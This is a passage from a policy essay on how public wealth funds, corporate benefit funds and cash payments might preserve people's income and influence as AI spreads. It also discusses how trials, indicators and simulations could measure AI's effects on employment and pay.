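The bill also lets the government spend the money on health care, education and housing, so people may not get all of it. Alaska spends most of the payout from a similar fund on public services. According to the bill's summary, the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state built up from oil revenue, holds over $89 billion and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. Since 2018, Alaska has limited withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value, much like the rule in the bill. That would be over $5,000 for each of some 740,000 residents if the legislature paid it all out. If Congress divided the AI fund's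 payout in the same way as Alaska, each American would get about $200.

#### Votes as well as dividends

The fund would also use its votes. Seven commissioners would manage it, no more than four of them from one party. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would name directors to each company's board. According to American Action Forum, these directors would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety even where that hurt the company financially, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

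This addresses influence more directly than the other measures described so far, because a public body could stop a company from doing something that harmed people. It also creates a conflict, because voters who depended on the payments might start to resent the safety rules that reduced them. If the commissioners blocked a product that would have raised the fund's value by 10%, the decision would cost each American $103 a year.

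American Action Forum's objections about competition are stronger than its general complaint about state control. The same commission would put directors on the boards of competing companies, and it would be hard to tell whether it was using them to coordinate the companies' behaviour, which the bill forbids. Companies might also try to win the government's favour instead of customers, for instance by asking the commission to support rules that keep new competitors out.

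The $200 million threshold is also a problem, because a company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing while one with $200 million would owe half its shares. Investors in a promising start-up would expect to lose half their stake as soon as it succeeded, so they would pay less for it from the beginning. Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed a gentler version, in which large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. The original owners' stake would then take about 27 years to fall by half.

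Congress has not passed the bill, which went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, citing Axios, reports that Sanders plans next year to reintroduce a different bill that would suspend advanced AI development. The idea of a public stake has wider support than Sanders's version of it. Newsday names President Donald Trump and Altman among those who have shown interest in the idea.

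### What the companies have offered

#### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a public wealth fund too. The summary of Sanders's bill quotes the paper's aim of giving every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in growth driven by AI. The fund would also reach people who could not legally buy shares in the leading AI developers while those companies were private.

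A fund that gives people a stake in AI-driven growth could also own shares in companies other than AI developers. If competition or free open-weight models keep AI cheap, developers may earn little while an insurer that has replaced its claims handlers with AI earns a lot. A fund that owned only developers would then pay out little at a time when many people had lost their jobs. A fund that owned shares in every large company would be safer, but it would gain less per dollar invested than a developer-only fund if developers captured the profits.

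As of December 2026, OpenAI's fund was still a proposal. The United States had no such fund, and nobody had committed the money or shares to start one.

#### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic went further in October, when its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that 5% of the company's shares would go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The money could go to charities or directly to "specific populations", and Anthropic gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem that may need bolder approaches.

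The company went public in November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that it had put 846.8 million shares in the fund, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November closing price of $87.64. A 5% yearly payout would be $3.7 billion, enough to give every American $11 or to pay a median full-time wage to about 60,000 people who had lost their jobs.

The rule for adding shares makes the fund grow faster than the company. The baseline is reportedly the $83 at which the shares first sold, so the board could add the next 2% at $124.50. The fund would then hold 7% of the company instead of 5%, and its value would have more than doubled, from $70 billion to $148 billion, while the share price rose by half. A fund like this could insure workers fairly well because it would grow most if AI became very profitable, but the board does not have to add any shares.

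Nobody outside Anthropic has a right to the fund's money. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and by late November it had announced no timetable for payments. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares, a company controlled by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A separate trust elects most of the board. People who received payments from the fund would have no vote through the founders' company or the trust.

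*Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (The New Indian Express) reports the company's larger claim that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. That figure includes the founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth. Canelakes points out that the filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. For the fund, that could be a year when the share price has fallen and many people have lost their jobs.

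### Cash

Cash is the easiest of the three to use, and governments already know how to deliver it. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, started a national basic income in November 2025. It pays each resident citizen about $200 every three months, whether or not they work.

Recipients can choose a bank transfer, a cheque or a digital token backed by US government debt. The token is recorded on a blockchain, a shared record of payments kept by many computers. The government sends it to recipients' digital wallets, and they can send it on to anyone else who has one. This could be useful in a country whose people live on scattered islands, many without a bank. But recipients need a phone and a connection, and unless the local shop accepts the token, someone has to exchange it for cash. Reportedly, hardly anyone chose the token for the first payment.

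Digital money can also come with conditions. In October 2020, the Chinese city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 people 200 yuan each in a trial of the country's digital currency, and any money left after a week disappeared. A government could use the same technology to forbid certain purchases, which it cannot do with banknotes. A payment system meant to protect people's independence should therefore let them move their money out of it immediately.

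Even without such controls, a payment can lose its value if it doesn't rise with prices. In 2010, Iran began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month to make up for cuts in fuel and food subsidies. The payments were worth over a quarter of the typical household's income at first. The government kept the basic amount the same for over a decade while prices rose several times over, so the payments lost most of their value without any politician having to announce a cut.

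Linking the payment to prices prevents this, but in a fast-growing economy the payment still shrinks relative to output. A payment of $1,000 is about 1.1% of current US output per person. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year. After ten years at that rate, the same $1,000 would be 0.2% of output per person. Linking the payment to total output would keep the share constant.

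#### What basic-income trials found

The best evidence from the United States comes from a trial that Altman helped to fund. From 2020 to 2023, the non-profit OpenResearch paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that those who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and earned about $1,500 a year less, excluding the payments. Most people therefore kept working, and those on the larger payment had much higher total incomes.

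In rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has been testing a 12-year basic income. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found in 2023 that recipients did not work less overall, but some moved from paid jobs to their own businesses. People who expected 12 years of payments started more businesses than people who got the same monthly amount for only two years. If people trust that payments will continue, that expectation can therefore matter as much as the money they have already received.

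These results counter the common worry that people with a basic income will stop working, but they are much weaker evidence about an economy with little work for anyone. In every trial, recipients could look for a job, and most of the people around them had one. The money also came from outside sources, so the trials did not test whether a tax base could support the payments or whether landlords would raise the rent once every tenant had another $1,000 a month.

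In another Kenyan experiment, Dennis Egger and colleagues studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 households and found that each dollar raised local output by about $2.50. Recipients bought from their neighbours' shops and farms, and the neighbours spent the money again. In an economy run by AI, a recipient's spending would go mostly to the owners of the machines, who might live in another country, so the payment would still feed her but would no longer provide her neighbours with an income.

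A trial restricted to people who had lost their jobs to AI would study the right people, but it would have the same limitation, because they would still be looking for work in an economy that mostly employs humans. It could show whether $1,000 a month helps them retrain or wait for a better offer, but not what happens when there are no better offers.

### Does a payment preserve influence?

Supporters of public funds expect recipients to defend the funds, because cutting the payments would annoy everyone who receives them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the opposite, because people who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer needs them.

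Alaska gives some support to both sides. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which fell from over $2,000 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee anyone a dividend. Voters were angry, and in 2018 they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full amount. The dividend has survived, but the legislature still usually pays much less than the old formula would give.

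Most Alaskans had jobs, and the state needed enough people to stay and work there. Future recipients might lack that advantage. Even with it, Alaskans did not get the full payment by voting alone. The case suggests that a democracy will keep a popular payment going, but it gives less reason to think that recipients can decide how large it is.

Giving each person her own shares would remove the yearly decision, but poor people have good reasons to sell. In 1992, Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or put them in investment funds that later collapsed, and a small group of owners ended up with much of the country's industry. Letting people spend only the returns, as in the design from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* described earlier, would prevent this, but it would also stop someone from selling her shares to pay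 for an operation.

If one commission holds everyone's shares, whoever captures the commission controls half the AI industry and everyone's payments. Dividing the shares among ten funds with separately chosen managers, and letting people move between funds, would make such a takeover harder. The funds would have a reason to compete for members, but members would probably choose the fund that paid the most rather than the one that voted its shares most carefully.

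### Countries without AI companies

Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, but AI trained in California can replace a call-centre worker in Manila. If the fund shared its $350 billion a year with the whole world, each person would get about $43, and American voters are unlikely to approve even that small a payment to people abroad.

A rich country can buy shares in AI companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, built from oil and gas revenue, already owns shares in thousands of foreign companies, including the large American technology firms. Poor countries cannot save enough to do this on a useful scale. To pay 50 million people $1,000 a year from a 5% return, a country would need a fund of $1 trillion, which is ten years of its entire output if it produces $2,000 per person annually.

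A country could tax the AI that its residents buy, but this raises little where few people can afford AI. The Marshall Islands pays its residents from a trust fund that the United States has financed, partly to compensate for the nuclear weapons it tested there. Few countries have a comparable claim, and the islanders' payments depend on agreements with a foreign government whose elections they cannot vote in.

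Some governments can still ask for a share of AI gains in advance. AI companies need copper, electricity and land for data centres, and a country that has these could demand company stock or reserved computing power instead of a one-time fee. If a country negotiated 5% of the capacity of a data centre with 100,000 processors, it would receive the use of 5,000 processors, worth about $131 million a year at $3 per processor per hour. In a country of 10 million people, that would be about $13 per person a year. The computing power might be worth more to the country's hospitals and schools than the equivalent cash, provided that the foreign operator kept supplying it.

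## Testing whether a measure preserves human income and influence

Most evidence for these measures comes from trials that give something to a few people and compare them with others who did not get it. This works well for medicines, since one patient's recovery does not make another ill, but less well for income, because people compete for the same jobs and customers and one person's gain can reduce what others earn.

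### When everyone gets the tool

Suppose 100 translators share an online marketplace. Customers order 1,000 jobs a month at $100 each, so each translator does 10 jobs and earns $1,000. Researchers then give ten of them an AI tool, and those ten get 15 jobs each. The other 90 translators share the remaining 850 jobs and earn about $944 each. The researchers compare $1,500 with $944 and report that the tool raises earnings by 59%. But total customer spending hasn't changed, so the ten translators' extra income came entirely from the other 90.

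Suppose all 100 translators get the tool. They compete by cutting prices to $80 a job, so customers order 1,100 jobs. Each translator earns $880, 12% less than before anyone had the tool.

Economists call these wider changes general-equilibrium effects, meaning the shifts in prices, wages and other people's choices that follow when a measure spreads through a market. They can also be favourable. If the lower price had brought in 1,500 jobs, each translator would have earned $1,200. The trial could not have shown which outcome would occur, because ten translators are too few to move the price.

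A trial's results can also go out of date before anyone publishes them. At the doubling time of 4.2 months mentioned earlier, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 20-fold during an 18-month trial.

### From more code to more software

Programming shows how much of a gain can disappear between a task and a market. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

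| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch did not rise in any of the four.

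The researchers matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today use it privately. To check that the method did not itself produce effects, they also applied it to developers who adopted ordinary coding tools. They could judge software quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

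The losses along the way fit a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. Their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.25. If both have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple), output at one stage is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is what AI delivers and *H* is the human effort that goes into checking and finishing it. Starting from 1 for both, doubling *X* raises *Y* by 21%. Even unlimited *X* raises it by only 26%. People who do the checking should have considerable bargaining power in such a process, at least until AI can check the work too, but the study did not measure anyone's pay.

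He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, saw the same bottleneck inside one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed, with the help of AI. The researchers used records on 802 developers. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes:

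effect = (change among those who started) − (change among those who did not)

If starters go from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while the others go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 6 pull requests a month. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3 by April 2026. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 46% increase to AI. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% to 18%, but neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Use of the tools wasn't randomised, so the estimates may include the effects of other habits that enthusiastic developers changed at the same time.

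Meanwhile, each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Quality did not get worse by rough measures. A trial that measured only how fast people wrote code would not have shown either the extra work for reviewers or the company's decision to give much of it to AI.

Across whole firms, the effects so far look smaller still. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues) estimates from data on more than 12,000 firms that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. In Denmark, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of AI use to government records and found no effect on earnings or hours, although workers reported that chatbots made them more productive.

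### What the main indicators can hide

Governments cannot run a trial on the whole economy, so they also need indicators that warn them when people are losing ground.

#### The labour share

The labour share, which statistical offices calculate from national accounts, comes closest to measuring what *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) predicts, but it is a poor guide to living standards. If the economy grows fivefold while the labour share falls from 60% to 15%, workers' total income still rises by 25%. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this relative disempowerment, which strong growth could hide.

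The labour share can also stay the same while most workers lose their jobs. Suppose a firm pays ten people $60,000 each, then dismisses nine and pays the last one $600,000 to run its AI systems. If the firm's income stays the same, so does labour's share of it. Statisticians also have to estimate how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for work and how much is a return on her van and tools. The labour share is therefore more useful alongside the median wage and the number of people with jobs.

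#### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records give a faster warning. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

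Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and base pay hardly changed, so an indicator based on layoffs or wages would have missed most of this change.

Accounts from companies fit the pattern. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its AI described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical staff have become a smaller share of the company's own hires. That share fell from 27% to 9%, according to BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Anthropic's AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. A company can therefore need fewer and fewer beginners even when human attention is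 its scarcest resource.

Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the national gap. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and train. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Taken separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler estimated both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and often became undetectable.

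The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because both affect largely the same jobs, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports similar findings on new workers' pay. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) points to interest rates.

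Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap remains when they control for remote work and kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which remote work would not explain. But they acknowledge that the gap is smaller when they account for education, and larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators, not proof of cause. AI probably explains some of the gap, but the evidence does not show how much. This matters for choosing a remedy. If employers avoid graduates because nobody is in the office to train them, a better AI tool would do little for those graduates.

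#### Automation and augmentation

The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Anthropic's AI by whether people hand over a task (automation) or use the AI to learn, get feedback or work through a task step by step (augmentation). Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of conversations from November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. PPC Land reports that augmentation had reached 53% by February 2026.

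These figures cover people chatting with the AI. In the same data, Anthropic found that automation remained dominant in the traffic that companies send through their own software. If an insurer's claims handlers use chats for help and the insurer then replaces them with a program that settles claims by itself, the augmentation share of chats may hardly change despite the lost jobs. The November shift may also partly reflect new features, since Anthropic was changing its product at the time, for example by adding a memory of past conversations.

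The index counts conversations, not hours or money, and covers only one company's customers, but it is still useful for sorting occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it this way and found that young people's employment had fallen mainly in occupations where automation was common.

#### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as product animations and architectural plans. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. AI has improved so much since then that this number is useful only as a starting point.

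The index's developers keep most of the projects and the freelancers' finished work private so that AI companies cannot train on them. The test measures what AI can do alone and counts only fully completed projects. An agent that did only 80% of the work on every project would score zero, even though a client might then need a freelancer for only a fifth of the hours. A high score would not prove that freelancers had lost work, because clients may still want someone they can talk to. Earnings can also fall long before full automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT appeared.

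#### Attempts to measure influence

No accepted index of human influence exists. Political scientists have come closest by comparing what people want with what governments do. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that average citizens' opinions had almost no effect on policy after accounting for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine in ten of these questions, and that the rich won only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed. When groups agree this often, a government can do what most people want even if most people have no influence over it.

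For economic influence, a simple start would be to measure how much of a person's income one decision-maker could stop:

C = Σ sᵢ²

Here *sᵢ* is the share of a person's income that comes from source *i*. Someone who earns equal amounts from twenty customers scores 0.05, and someone whose only income is one government payment scores 1. Many tax offices could calculate the score from existing records. The score would miss the risk that all twenty customers buy the same AI system in the same year, so it would need to be used with a measure of how easily AI could replace the person.

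### Trials that include the people who lose

In the translator example, researchers could have avoided the mistake by giving the tool to every translator in some randomly chosen marketplaces and to none in the others. Average earnings would then reflect any fall in prices and any work that translators took from one another.

A better experiment also varies the share of people in each area who get help. In a French experiment published in 2013, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly varied, across 235 local areas, the share of young jobseekers offered help with their search. Those who got help were more likely to have a stable job eight months later, but part of their gain came at the expense of jobseekers who got no help. The same design would show whether AI representatives raise workers' pay overall or only help some workers get ahead of others.

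The best unit to randomise depends on where people compete. Randomising whole firms is convenient, but a firm that gets a better tool may take customers from one that does not. Randomising regions captures more of these effects, though remote workers compete across regions. Online marketplaces are the easiest to control, but freelancers can move to another website. To learn about bargaining power as well as pay, researchers could record how often workers turn down an offer and whether the customer then makes a better one.

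An organisation that cannot give everyone a tool at once can draw lots for who gets it first. This staggered rollout costs little and everyone eventually gets the tool, but there is no one left to compare with once the last group has it. It is also hard to isolate the tool's effect if AI changes during the rollout. He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three new AI models from the general rise in AI use. As a check, they estimated the effect of an imaginary model release in August 2025, and it was as large as the estimates for the real ones. Randomising which model people got, as well as when they started, would have solved this.

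#### How many marketplaces a trial needs

Randomising whole marketplaces makes a trial much larger. With equal numbers of marketplaces in two groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ_b² + σ_w² / m) / δ²

marketplaces. The number 2.8 reflects two common choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The other values here are assumptions, not measurements:

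- σ_b = 6%, the typical difference in wage growth between marketplaces that have nothing to do with the trial.
- σ_w = 40%, the typical difference in wage growth between workers in the same marketplace.
- *m* = 100 or 1,000, the number of workers in each marketplace.
- δ = 5%, 2% or 1%, the effect on average wages that the trial should detect.

| Effect on wages | Marketplaces needed, with 100 workers each | Marketplaces needed, with 1,000 workers each |
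|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66 | 48 |
| 2% | About 410 | About 300 |
| 1% | About 1,630 | About 1,180 |

Having ten times as many workers in each marketplace reduces the number of marketplaces needed by only about a quarter, because everyone in a marketplace shares its good and bad years. A large freelance platform could probably find 66 separate markets by pairing trades with regions, such as legal translation from Spanish for American clients, but it would struggle to find 1,630.

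Real trials are noisy too. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combined three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Effects on employment may be much smaller. Executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) expect AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expect a rise of 0.5%. If employment varied as much as wages do in the example, detecting a 0.7% change would take over 3,000 marketplaces. Trials can therefore identify measures with large effects, but most could not distinguish a slightly helpful measure from a useless one.

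### Economies made of AI agents

Researchers can simulate thousands of markets at little cost. They give AI agents the roles of workers, employers and customers, let them trade with and without a measure, and compare the results. In a simulated market, for example, Microsoft researchers found agents that accepted the first offer they received, a fault that a marketplace could fix before any real customer lost money.

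Wages are harder to predict with AI models than survey answers are. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and the result held for experiments that were unpublished when its training ended. But survey answers have no financial consequences for the people who give them, whereas a worker who turns down a job may be unable to pay her rent. Copies of one AI model may also behave more alike than people do, which would make a simulated market more likely than a real one to shift all at once.

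A simulation should predict real outcomes correctly before anyone relies on it. For instance, researchers could simulate the French job market as it was before the experiment and check whether the simulation reproduces the losses among jobseekers who received no help. The published study may have been in the model's training data, so recording predictions for a trial that has not finished would be a harder test. Researchers could use simulations that pass to narrow twenty versions of a measure down to the two worth testing on people.

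Real trials then need repeating with each new generation of AI. A platform could keep a few dozen marketplaces permanently in the experiment and repeat the random assignment whenever a much better model appears, while also testing how well that model does the job alone. In Demirer and colleagues' results, autocomplete alone raised commits by 40%, so a study that stopped there would have missed most of the later 180% increase.

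### Thresholds that start help automatically

Legislatures can take years to respond to a change in the job market. They could instead decide in advance that payments start when an indicator crosses a threshold. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed paying people automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. Unemployment crossed that threshold in mid-2024 without a recession that year, so a country using the rule would have started payments on a false alarm.

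The unemployment rate would also be slow to reveal the changes described above. A graduate who stays at university or takes a job in a café because nobody hires junior programmers does not count as unemployed. The gap for young workers would be a more sensitive trigger, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes updated figures on its *Canaries dashboard*. But a law would have to specify the method in advance. Using payroll data up to July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported a decline of 13%, after adjusting for changes at each firm. Using a simpler method, they later put the gap at that date at 15%. A threshold of 14% would have triggered payments only under the later method.

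False alarms become more likely when officials check often. If random variation pushes an indicator over its threshold in 2.3% of months, and the months are independent, there is a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring the indicator to stay over its threshold for three months in a row would nearly eliminate false alarms, but people who needed help would wait two months longer.

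If crossing the threshold only starts cash payments, the test need not identify the cause, because someone who cannot find work needs the money whether the cause is AI or remote work. The cause matters much more if crossing the threshold raises a tax on AI companies, because they would have good reason to argue in court that something else was the cause.

### Data that companies keep

The most useful data would show how much AI each firm uses and what then happens to its hiring, pay and prices. AI companies know how much their customers use, payroll companies know who those customers employ, and freelance platforms know what each worker bid. Hardly anyone can combine these records. Firms that run open-weight models themselves may not appear in any AI company's records.

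Researchers often depend on companies being willing to share internal records. Demirer and colleagues used records from Microsoft, and He and colleagues used records from a company that shared them on condition of anonymity. He and colleagues describe this company as an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited use of the tools, so they treat their results as an upper limit for the industry. Companies where AI had failed, or had replaced many people, would have less reason to share their records.

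A national statistics office could link the records without publishing any firm's figures, as the Danish researchers did with surveys and government data. It could use trusted execution environments to run an agreed calculation on an AI company's records without copying them. The law would need to require companies to take part, and researchers would need to publish their questions before seeing the data. Otherwise, companies could wait for the results and then choose which to release.
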